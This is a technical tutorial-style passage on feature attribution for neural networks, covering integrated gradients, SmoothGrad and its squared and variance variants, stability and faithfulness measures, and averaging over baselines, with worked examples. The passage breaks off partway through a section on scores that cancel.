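# Smoothing and Averaging Feature Attributions: Stability, Faithfulness and the Smoothed Model

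## Attributions, stability and faithfulness

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It is a vector with one score per input feature, measuring how much that feature mattered to the output. The scores can show, for example, which pixels pushed an image classifier towards the label "gazelle", or which entries in a loan application lowered the applicant's rating. Developers use attributions to debug models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also describes a doctor using one alongside a network's diagnosis to see which part of a medical image led to the diagnosis.

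Many attribution methods can give very different scores to two inputs that no person could tell apart and that the model classifies identically. The common remedy is to compute many attributions, using noisy copies of the input, several reference inputs or several methods, and report their mean. The mean is usually more stable, but it is harder to establish whether it still describes the original model.

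### The raw gradient and integrated gradients

The model f maps the features of an input x to one number, such as the score for one class. The simplest attribution is the raw gradient, the derivative of f with respect to each feature at x. Its entry for feature i is the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed slightly and the others stayed fixed.

A derivative describes f only near x, which is a problem where f has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at x = 1 and staying there. The raw gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so the model's only feature gets no credit for the increase.

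Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image. It takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from x′ to x, averages, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-feature example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the gradient entries times the feature steps add up to the slope of f along the line, and integrating that slope gives the total change in f.

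Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where two baselines produce different attributions, each correct for its own baseline. With baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With baseline (1, 0), the scores are (0, 1), because only the second feature differs from the baseline.

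### Why raw gradients look noisy

Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU units, which pass positive signals through and turn negative ones into zero. For a given input, some units are on and others are off, and as long as that pattern holds, the network is a linear function with a constant gradient. When the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches, a different linear function takes over. The two functions have the same value at the boundary, so the output barely changes there, but the gradient changes abruptly.

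Gradients at nearby inputs tend to be less related in deeper networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLU units per layer, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the plot resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs still had related gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise. They also proved that in plain feedforward networks the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. At ten layers, this factor is about one in a thousand. The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged alongside its output.

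The proof assumes pairs of inputs whose patterns of active units overlap no more than chance would produce, which does not hold for two inputs inside the same linear region. The analysis concerns networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to lessen during training.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved a picture in a random direction by so little that the first and last images look the same. A trained image classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel still swung widely, even when measured as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient.

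*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-feature function that shows the same effect. Call the features a and b, and let k be the whole-number part of the gap |a − b|. When k is even, f(a, b) = max(a, b) − k/2. When k is odd, f(a, b) = min(a, b) + (k + 1)/2. This divides the plane into diagonal stripes where the output changes only with the larger feature if k is even and only with the smaller if k is odd. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the raw gradient is (1, 0), so only a seems to matter. At (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1), so only b seems to matter. The output is always within half a unit of the average of a and b.

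### Measuring stability

Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed an early measure of it, the largest ratio of the change in the attribution to the change in the input within a neighbourhood. For ReLU gradients this ratio can grow without limit, because the gradient jumps by a fixed amount however short the step across the edge. In the striped function, the point (20, 11.9) is about 0.07 from the nearest edge, and the ratio there is about 20. For an input 0.001 from the edge, the ratio is about 1,400.

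Yeh and colleagues drop the division. Writing φ(f, x) for the attribution at x, they define max-sensitivity within a radius r as

SENS_MAX(φ, f, x, r) = max ‖φ(f, y) − φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

In words, max-sensitivity is the largest distance between the attribution at x and the attribution at any input y within distance r of x. Lower values mean more stable attributions. For the raw gradient of the striped function at (20, 11.9), a radius of r = 0.2 includes part of the next stripe. The gradients in the two stripes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the max-sensitivity is √2, or about 1.41. With r = 0.05, every y is in the same stripe as x and the max-sensitivity is 0. Because the value depends on r, it is almost meaningless when reported without the radius.

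Nobody can check every neighbour of an input on a real network, so Yeh and colleagues sample 50 at random, which can miss the one whose attribution differs most. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they let each pixel change by up to 0.1 and scaled attributions to length 1. The largest difference they found for the raw gradient averaged 0.86, which corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees between the two attributions.

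Integrated gradients are very stable on the striped function. With baseline (0, 0), the scores are roughly (10.12, 5.88) at the first point and (10.13, 5.97) at the second, so they barely change, while the raw gradient flips. On the MNIST network the improvement was slight (0.77 against 0.86, without the multiplication by distance), so averaging along one line to a baseline evidently doesn't stabilize attributions in general.

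*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines stability differently, adding up the change in the attribution over the whole neighbourhood instead of taking the maximum, so it penalises rare, large jumps less. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate their scores from random samples, so two runs on the same input can disagree. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) measures how far down the ranking of features the order can be trusted from run to run. The raw gradient is the same on every run, but it is unstable as measured by max-sensitivity. Another property is stability across models retrained on the same data, which end up with different weights.

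### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model actually computes. Nobody has a list of the true scores for a deep network, so every measure of it is indirect. Yeh and colleagues treat the attribution as a forecast. Shift the input, use the scores to predict how far the output will move, and compare the prediction with what the model does:

INFD(φ, f, x) = E[(I · φ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

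Here I is a random shift that the test subtracts from the input, and E is the average over those shifts. The product I · φ multiplies each feature's shift by its score and adds the results to get the predicted change in output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, so a lower value means a more faithful attribution. The product only makes sense if the scores are rates, measured in output per unit of feature.

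At (20, 11.9), the striped function outputs 16. Suppose the shift lowers either a or b by 4, with equal chance. The output falls to 14 in both cases. The raw gradient (1, 0) predicts a fall of 4 when a is lowered and 0 when b is lowered. It is wrong by 2 each time, so its infidelity is 4. The scores (0.5, 0.5) predict a fall of 2 both times, so their infidelity is 0. If the shift is only 0.05, lowering a lowers the output by exactly 0.05 and lowering b doesn't change it, so the raw gradient is exactly right and (0.5, 0.5) is slightly off.

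| Attribution at (20, 11.9) | Max-sensitivity, r = 0.2 | Infidelity, shifts of 4 | Infidelity, shifts of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, here (1, 0) | 1.41 | 4 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) at every input | 0 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| (0, 0) at every input | 0 | 4 | 0.00125 |

The ranking depends on the size of the shift, both in this example and in general. Yeh and colleagues prove that when each shift changes only one feature, the attribution with the least infidelity approaches the raw gradient as the shifts shrink to zero. If the only shift is a jump to a baseline, any attribution with the least infidelity satisfies completeness once each score is multiplied by the distance its feature moved. An attribution can therefore be called faithful only with respect to a stated kind of shift.

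Modest evidence suggests that attributions with lower infidelity are more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures that paired a bird or a frog with a caption, one relying on the image and the other on the caption. They showed attributions to 16 people and asked which half the classifier relied on. People were right 47% of the time with raw gradients (infidelity 0.55), no better than chance, and 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity. But the shifts in that test removed the left or right half of the picture, and participants had to judge which half mattered, so the test favoured the attribution that minimised infidelity.

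An older approach is the removal test, which deletes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. A big fall is evidence for the attribution. In the striped function at (20, 12.1), setting a to 0 lowers the output by 10 and setting b to 0 lowers it by 6.1. The raw gradient ranks b first there, even though removing a causes the larger fall. At (20, 11.9), where removing a also causes the larger fall, it ranks a first. Removal tests can mislead because a picture with its top pixels scrambled resembles nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop for that reason alone. They could find no empirical test that separated a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or from damage done by the test itself, so they argued from axioms.

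### Why stability cannot be the whole aim

An attribution that returns the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0, at every radius and on every model. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation is therefore the best possible by this measure, even though it may be nonsense. The last row of the table shows such an attribution.

The row above it looks better because (0.5, 0.5) happens to suit the striped function. For the model 3a − b, the same scores are just as stable, but their infidelity for shifts of 4 rises from 0 to 68. Max-sensitivity doesn't reflect this difference because its formula compares attributions only with each other, not with the model's output.

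If a model behaves differently at two neighbouring inputs, a faithful attribution ought to differ too, so not every jump in an attribution is a fault. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue this using a small network trained to separate two rings of points. They shifted some inputs slightly, keeping only shifts that left the predicted class unchanged. For some of the shifted inputs, the network's internal representation was still far from the original's and resembled that of the other class. They therefore propose dividing the change in the attribution by the change in the model's representation or output, so that an attribution isn't penalised for changing when the model's behaviour does.

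That is a fairer measure. It allows attributions to vary but doesn't require them to, so a constant attribution, which makes the numerator zero, still gets a perfect score.

The raw gradient of max(a, b) is (1, 0) at (10, 9.9) and (0, 1) at (10, 10.1). This is the same flip as in the striped function, with the same max-sensitivity of 1.41 at radius 0.2. But the gradient of max(a, b) flips only once, along the diagonal, which divides two large regions where the model relies on different features. At (20, 5), with shifts of 4, the raw gradient has infidelity 0 and the scores (0.5, 0.5) have infidelity 4, the reverse of the result for the striped function. Yet averaging the gradient over a large enough neighbourhood gives something close to (0.5, 0.5) for both functions.

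Smilkov and colleagues introduced the best-known method of averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. They left open whether, in real networks, the scattered pixels in a raw gradient are central to how the network decides or are "essentially meaningless local variations" in the slope. We can't tell from a steadier picture, because it would look just as steady in either case.

The attribution (0.5, 0.5) is the exact gradient of (a + b)/2. This function is a surrogate, meaning a function other than the original model whose behaviour an attribution describes exactly. It approximates the striped function closely but max(a, b) poorly. Every kind of averaging that makes an attribution stable raises the same question of which function the stable attribution describes.

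## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad averages raw gradients taken at noisy copies of the input. As the number of copies grows, this average converges to the gradient of a blurred version of the model.

### The algorithm and its variants

To explain the output of a model f at an input x, SmoothGrad takes three steps:

1. Add random noise ε to x, drawing each entry independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
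2. Compute the raw gradient of f at the noisy copy x + ε.
3. Repeat both steps N times and average the N gradients, entry by entry.

In symbols, SG(x) = (1/N) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ).

Smilkov and colleagues had no quantitative test for a good attribution, so they chose N and σ by eye. They saw little change in the pictures beyond N = 50. Noise levels between 10% and 20% of the input range gave pictures that were sharp but still followed the structure of the photograph, although the best level varied from image to image. Later users have mostly stayed near these values. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) averaged 15 copies. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used a noise level of 15% of the range, and *FedXCrop* (2026), which explains a crop-disease detector, used 20 copies at 10%.

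At these noise levels, the copies are far from x. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, and the noise changes all of them. With σ at 10% of the range, a typical copy is a tenth as far from x as an all-black image is from an all-white one. That distance varies by well under 1% from copy to copy, so in practice SmoothGrad never computes a gradient at a point close to x. Along any single direction, though, the shift is only about σ.

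The same averaging works for other attributions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad as the average of any chosen attribution over noisy copies of the input. With integrated gradients and a fixed baseline x′, completeness holds for each copy, so the averaged scores sum to the average of f(x + ε) minus f(x′).

Two variants combine the gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient entry before averaging. Hooker and colleagues call it unpublished, although it was the default in SmoothGrad's public code. VarGrad takes the variance of each entry across the copies instead of the mean. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* uses the name "SmoothGrad Squared" for the square of the average, not the average of the squares. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so Hooker and colleagues' version equals the *Debugging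 Tests* version plus VarGrad.

| One feature's gradient across the copies | SmoothGrad | Average of squares | Square of average | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 in half, −3 in half | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 in half, 0 in half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

SmoothGrad gives no credit to a feature whose effect keeps reversing. VarGrad gives none to a feature whose effect is strong and constant.

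### The gradient of a smoothed model

The smoothed model replaces the output at x with the average output over noisy copies of x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

The central result about SmoothGrad is that the gradient of this function is the average of the original model's gradients:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

To see why, raise one feature of x by a small amount h. Every noisy copy moves by the same h, so the change in the smoothed output is the average of the changes at the copies:

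[f_σ(x + h) − f_σ(x)] / h = E[(f(x + ε + h) − f(x + ε)) / h]

As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the derivative of f_σ and the fraction on the right becomes the derivative of f at x + ε. A ReLU network has no derivative on the boundaries between its linear regions, but with Gaussian noise, x + ε has zero probability of landing on a boundary. The network's slope is also bounded, so a few extreme copies have little effect on the average.

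*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma et al., 2024) derives the same result from convolution, which blurs one function with another. Differentiating a blurred function gives the same answer as blurring its derivative. As the width of the blur goes to zero, the smoothed gradient approaches the original gradient.

The result requires a function without jumps, a condition that ReLU networks meet but decision trees do not. For example, a step function that outputs 0 below x = 0 and 1 above it has slope 0 at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns 0 for every σ. But the smoothed step rises gradually from 0 to 1, so its slope is positive everywhere.

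For a single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(0, x), the raw gradient is 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive. The averaged gradient is therefore the probability that x + ε is positive. That probability is Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Between x = −0.1σ and x = 0.1σ, the raw gradient jumps from 0 to 1, while the averaged gradient rises from 0.46 to 0.54.

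At x = 0, the smoothed unit outputs about 0.4σ, while the original ReLU outputs 0. At x = −σ, the ReLU's raw gradient is 0, but the averaged gradient is 0.16 because some noisy copies switch the unit on.

The same calculation works for the striped function and for max(a, b). The table gives the score for feature a when N is very large. Feature b gets the remainder, since the two scores always sum to 1.

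| Function and input | Raw gradient | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, (20, 11.9) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Striped, (20, 12.1) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| max(a, b), (10, 9.9) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| max(a, b), (10, 10.1) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| max(a, b), (20, 5) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

At σ = 1, SmoothGrad averages out the stripes, but at (20, 5) it still assigns all the credit for max(a, b) to a. At σ = 100, it gives nearly equal scores for both functions everywhere in the table. SmoothGrad can distinguish the functions at σ = 1 because the stripes are narrow compared with the noise, while the two regions of max(a, b) are wide compared with it. This is also why the same smoothing can lower infidelity for one model and raise it for another.

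### The slope of the best linear fit

SmoothGrad has a second interpretation that involves no gradients of f. Write y for the noisy copy x + ε and p for the Gaussian density. The smoothed model is then

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(y) p(y − x) dy

Here x appears only inside the density, so differentiating with respect to x leaves f untouched. The derivative of p(y − x) is p(y − x) × (y − x)/σ², and y − x is the noise ε. Hence

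∇f_σ(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

Combining this with the earlier result gives Stein's lemma, E[∇f(x + ε)] = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ². For the ReLU unit at x = 0, the copies with positive noise contribute ε² and the others contribute 0. The average is σ²/2, and dividing by σ² gives ½, as before. The right-hand side uses only the model's outputs, so a user without access to gradients can estimate it. It also gives the correct slope for the smoothed step function, where averaging gradients fails.

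Now suppose we want the linear function c + w · ε that best predicts the outputs at the noisy copies. The best c and w minimise

E[(f(x + ε) − c − w · ε)²]

The noise has mean 0 and uncorrelated entries, each with variance σ², so setting the derivatives to zero gives c = f_σ(x) and w = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ². This w is SmoothGrad, and it also has the lowest infidelity for Gaussian shifts of size σ. Because c is the smoothed model's output, the fitted line usually differs from f(x) at ε = 0. For the ReLU unit at 0, the line is about 0.4σ + 0.5ε.

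LIME fits a simple model to outputs at perturbed inputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and a continuous form of LIME they call C-LIME have the same expected output when both sample from the same Gaussian. The theorem also covers noise that is larger for some features than for others, or correlated between features.

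C-LIME fits a plain linear model by least squares, whereas ordinary LIME gives more weight to samples near x, penalises complicated explanations and, by default, sorts feature values into bins before fitting. The theorem doesn't cover those steps, so it doesn't establish that SmoothGrad is equivalent to LIME as people usually run it.

SmoothGrad also needs far fewer samples than C-LIME. Each noisy copy gives SmoothGrad a gradient, which contains a slope for every feature, but gives C-LIME only a single output value. For the 150,528-entry image, C-LIME's least-squares fit has no unique solution until there are more noisy copies than entries. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues derive bounds in which the number of copies grows with ln d for SmoothGrad and with d ln d for C-LIME, where d is the number of features. Their experiments needed far fewer copies than the bounds suggest, but SmoothGrad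 still converged faster.

### Two sources of stability

The randomness that SmoothGrad adds averages out as N, the number of noisy copies, grows. The jumps in the raw gradient aren't random but come from the model, and how far SmoothGrad evens them out depends on σ, the standard deviation of the added noise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, doesn't separate these effects when it says that the added noise and the gradient noise cancel out when averaged, leaving the main signal.

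Averaging more noisy copies reduces sampling error. For the ReLU unit at x = 0, each copy gives a slope of 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the average of N copies has a standard error of 0.5/√N, which is 0.13 for N = 15 and 0.07 for N = 50. The difference between two independent runs with N = 50 has a standard deviation of 0.1. This is larger than the true change of 0.08 between x = −0.1σ and x = 0.1σ, so sampling error can easily hide or reverse that change. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many copies.

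Using the same 50 noise vectors for every input removes the disagreement between runs, but it doesn't make the averaged gradient continuous. As x moves, its noisy copies cross the kink one by one, and the average jumps by 1/50 each time.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing each unit's share among that unit's inputs. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) study the sampling error of averaged LRP attributions in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of m samples by a multiple of the samples' range divided by √m. Their bound on this range is a product of the sizes of the weights in every layer for gradients, but it does not depend on the weights for a family of rules called LRP-β.

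That independence doesn't always produce a useful bound. With β = 0 the range is 1, but with β = 1 it is 3 × 4ⁿ⁻¹ for an n-layer network, which is about 786,000 for ten layers.

Binder and colleagues also measured the error on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, by averaging each photograph's attributions over two separate sets of noisy copies and measuring the distance between the two averages. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the median distance with 25 copies was 447 times as large for squared gradients as for LRP with β = 0. Most of that gap came from the different scales of the scores. After they scaled each average to length 1, the ratio was 2.2 with 25 copies and 3.1 with 100. Against LRP with β = 1, the ratio was 1.0 with 25 copies and 1.3 with 100. LRP therefore often needs fewer copies to produce a stable average, but this is not evidence that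 that average describes the model better.

**Increasing σ changes the quantity that SmoothGrad estimates.** As N grows, SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of f_σ, not the gradient of f. For the striped function at (20, 11.9) with σ = 0.1, averaging a million copies would bring the scores very close to (0.76, 0.24). Moving them closer to the raw gradient of (1, 0) would require a smaller σ rather than more copies.

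A larger σ also makes the expected SmoothGrad more stable. For any model whose gradient never exceeds a length G, Stein's lemma gives a bound of about 0.8G/σ on how much the expected SmoothGrad changes per unit of distance between two inputs. Agarwal and colleagues give a bound of G/(2σ), which is too small. For example, if f(x) = |x|, then G is 1 and the expected SmoothGrad is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1. This rises by 0.08 between x = 0 and x = 0.1σ, but their bound allows only 0.05.

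The corrected bound still falls in proportion to 1/σ and doesn't depend on the number of features. It guarantees stability, but it depends on the model only through its steepest slope. Two models with the same steepest slope therefore get the same guarantee, even if they rely on different features.

### What the noise level removes

Thinking of f as a sum of waves makes the effect of σ more precise. Take a single wave, sin(ωx), where a larger ω means faster variation. At a noisy copy, the angle-sum formula gives

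sin(ωx + ωε) = sin(ωx) cos(ωε) + cos(ωx) sin(ωε)

The noise is symmetric, so sin(ωε) averages to 0. The average of cos(ωε) is exp(−σ²ω²/2). Smoothing therefore multiplies the wave's height by this factor without changing its shape or position. With many features, the same formula holds with ω as the length of the frequency vector.

After smoothing, a wave ten times as long as σ keeps 82% of its height, one four times as long keeps 29%, and one twice as long keeps 0.7%. The stripes in the striped function repeat every 2 units of a − b, and at σ = 1 the noise in a − b has a standard deviation of √2. The longest wave in the pattern therefore keeps only exp(−π²), or about 0.00005, of its height, which is why the stripes disappear from the table.

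These frequencies describe how the output changes as pixel values change, not the fine and coarse patterns visible across a photograph. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) warns against confusing the two.

Differentiation has the opposite effect to smoothing, because it multiplies the height of a wave by its frequency ω. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet its slope ranges from −9 to 11. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore describe the gradient as a high-pass filter, which emphasises fast variation, and the noise as a low-pass filter, which suppresses it. Together they form a band-pass filter. For the signed average, the combined factor is ω exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is largest at ω = 1/σ. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) adopts the same account.

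The choice of σ can therefore reverse a ranking. Let f(a, b) = sin(3a) + 2b, and explain the output at (0, 0). The raw gradient is (3, 2), which ranks a first. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 converges to about (0.97, 2), which ranks b first. Both describe f correctly at their own scale, because a has the larger effect for tiny changes, but its effect soon levels off and reverses. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, lists this dependence on the noise level among the main weaknesses of gradient smoothing.

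Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, came to a conclusion that seems to contradict all this: SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient. They expanded its expected output as the raw gradient plus a series of higher derivatives multiplied by powers of σ, and they found no separate smoothing term in it. But the series itself does the smoothing. For sin(ωx), it multiplies the raw gradient by

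1 − σ²ω²/2 + σ⁴ω⁴/8 − …

which is the expansion of exp(−σ²ω²/2).

Seo and colleagues' expansion also assumes that f has higher derivatives, and inside a linear region of a ReLU network these are all zero. For the ReLU unit at x = 0.1σ, the series would give an average gradient of 1, but the correct value is 0.54. Seo and colleagues reply that networks can approximate smooth functions closely. But two functions can have nearly equal outputs and very different slopes, as x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) do.

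### Averages of absolute or squared gradients

The smoothed-model result applies only if the gradients are averaged with their signs. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of absolute values generally differs from the absolute value of the average, so an average of absolute gradients is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Taking absolute values after averaging, for display, is less of a problem because it hides the signs but keeps the magnitudes of the gradient of f_σ.

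Squaring before averaging breaks the link for the same reason, and with several features there may be no surrogate. For f(a, b) = ab, the raw gradient is (b, a), and SmoothGrad-Squared converges to (b² + σ², a² + σ²). If this were the gradient of some function, the function's total change from (0, 0) to (2, 1) would be the same along every path. Raising a first and then b gives 4 + 3σ², but the reverse order gives 2 + 3σ², so no function has these scores as its gradient.

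The average squared gradient still measures how steep the original model f tends to be in each feature near x, regardless of direction. It can rank features differently from the signed average. For sin(3a) + 2b at (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, SmoothGrad ranks b first, but SmoothGrad-Squared ranks a first, with scores of about 4.55 for a and 4 for b. The score for a never falls below about 4.5, however large σ becomes, because squaring stops the positive and negative slopes from cancelling.

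This matters for Mehrpanah and colleagues' theory of the squared version. Their formula multiplies the model's frequencies by a factor that vanishes as σ grows, which would send the score for a to zero. The band-pass account is correct for signed averages, but this formula doesn't extend it to squared ones. They do show that SmoothGrad-Squared pictures for ResNet-50 change with the noise level, but those changes need another explanation.

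VarGrad measures how much a feature's slope varies around x, which makes it even less like an ordinary attribution. In the expansion by Seo and colleagues, the raw gradient doesn't appear, and the leading terms are squared second derivatives. For the linear model 3a − b, VarGrad gives both features 0, even though the output depends on both. For ab, it gives both features σ² at every input. Sarpong and Commey suggest using VarGrad alongside SmoothGrad.

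### Other kernels and the choice of σ

The weighting that defines the neighbourhood is called the kernel, and it need not be Gaussian. Zhou and colleagues separate the kernel φ from the density p used to generate the copies. They draw shifts t from p and weight each gradient by φ(t)/p(t). As N grows, the kernel alone determines the limit, and p affects only how quickly the average converges. SmoothGrad uses the same Gaussian for φ and p, so every weight is 1.

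Changing the kernel changes the smoothed model. A rectangular kernel of half-width w weights every shift between −w and w equally. For a single feature, the averaged gradient is then (f(x + w) − f(x − w))/(2w), the rise across the interval divided by its length. This kernel multiplies the height of a wave of angular frequency ω by sin(ωw)/(ωw), which is negative for some frequencies, so it can invert a wave that a Gaussian would only shrink.

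Zhou and colleagues also tested a heavy-tailed kernel they call the Poisson kernel. About 6% of its shifts exceed ten times its width, so some copies land far from x.

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* reports experiments in which the shape of the kernel mattered little. It gives scores for localization, which is how well an attribution picks out the labelled object in a photograph. The five kernels scored between 0.67 and 0.70 when applied to the input, against 0.64 for the raw gradient. A high score shows that the attribution highlights what a person would point to, which may not be what the model used.

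Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing the noise level σ so that a set share of the random shifts to the input are no larger than the largest value in the data minus the mean value. If the mean is halfway along the range, a 95% share gives a σ of 26% of the range, and a 99% share gives 19%. This rule replaces judgement by eye, but it depends on the data and not on how quickly the model's output varies.

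Adding noise can also make a copy invalid by pushing pixels outside the permitted range. A fully black pixel leaves the range in half of all copies, whatever the value of σ. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these invalid values as a source of noise introduced by SmoothGrad and reports that their share is up to 12.6%. Some implementations clip the noisy pixels to keep the images valid, but a clipped pixel no longer changes with small changes in x, so the proof that the average is the gradient of f_σ fails.

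*FedXCrop* sets σ as a percentage of each image's own range, so a high-contrast photograph gets more noise than a low-contrast one. Each attribution still approximates the gradient of a smoothed model, but the two photographs have different smoothed models, so a difference between their attributions may come from σ alone.

None of these rules for σ depends on whether the model relies on the detail that smoothing removes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to get clearer pictures but acknowledges that the noise this removes might encode real features of the learned model.

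## Averaging over baselines

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients can instead be averaged over different baselines x′, with the input held fixed. This average still describes the original model, but the choice of baselines determines what the input is compared with.

### How one baseline shapes the scores

Each integrated-gradients score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between feature i and its baseline value. With a black baseline, this difference is 0 for every black pixel. The black parts of a killer whale therefore score 0, even if they helped the network recognise the whale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that any single-colour baseline gives a score of 0 to pixels of its own colour. In the paper's medical example, a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but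 with a baseline of all zeros it scores 0 for the model's prediction of high risk.

The choice of baseline also affects how well integrated gradients performs in tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a score that combines the results of adding and removing the top-ranked pixels, where higher is better. On 500 ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zeros baseline, 0.27 with the mean colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the input.

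Sturmfels and colleagues consider several replacements for the black image, each with a drawback. The valid image farthest from the input shares no pixel values with it, but contains a lot of information about the input and so represents missing information poorly. With a blurred copy, pixels that resemble their neighbours get little attribution. An image of random noise is not biased toward any colour, but some input pixels will happen to match it and get almost no attribution.

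Averaging over many noise images evens out those chance matches, but it doesn't always remove the blind spot. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, integrated gradients gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the average over baselines depends only on the mean baseline. Averaging over a black and a white baseline is the same as using one mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels score 0.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw the baselines from the training data. They call the method expected gradients:

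EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The average is over random training examples x′ and random positions α on the line from x′ to x. In practice:

1. Draw a training example x′ and a number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply each entry by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
3. Repeat both steps and average the results.

Expected gradients computes one gradient per baseline, whereas a full run of integrated gradients takes 20 to 300. Erion and colleagues wanted a method that needed little compute because they penalised networks for undesirable attributions during training. One draw per example was enough, since the errors averaged out over many training steps. Explaining a single prediction takes more draws. Erion and colleagues used 100 for their pictures, and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. With the same number of gradients, expected gradients converges more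 slowly than integrated gradients with one baseline.

Completeness carries over to the average. For each baseline the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), so

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = E[f(x) − f(x′)] = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

The scores sum to the difference between the output being explained and the mean output over the baselines, which generally differs from the output at the mean baseline. Suppose a toy model predicts risk as (b − 5)², where b is blood sugar and 5 is normal. With baselines of 3 and 7, the mean risk is 4. A patient at 5 has a risk of 0 and a score of −4, because normal blood sugar puts this patient's risk below the baseline average. A single baseline of 5 would give that patient a score of 0. A patient at 0 has a risk of 25 and a score of 21, so averaging avoids the score of 0 that an all-zeros baseline would give.

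### When scores cancel

Averaging can also remove a feature from the explanation. Let f = x₁ + x₂, and suppose we explain its output of 1.5 at (0.5, 1) using two equally likely baselines.

| Attribution at (0.5, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
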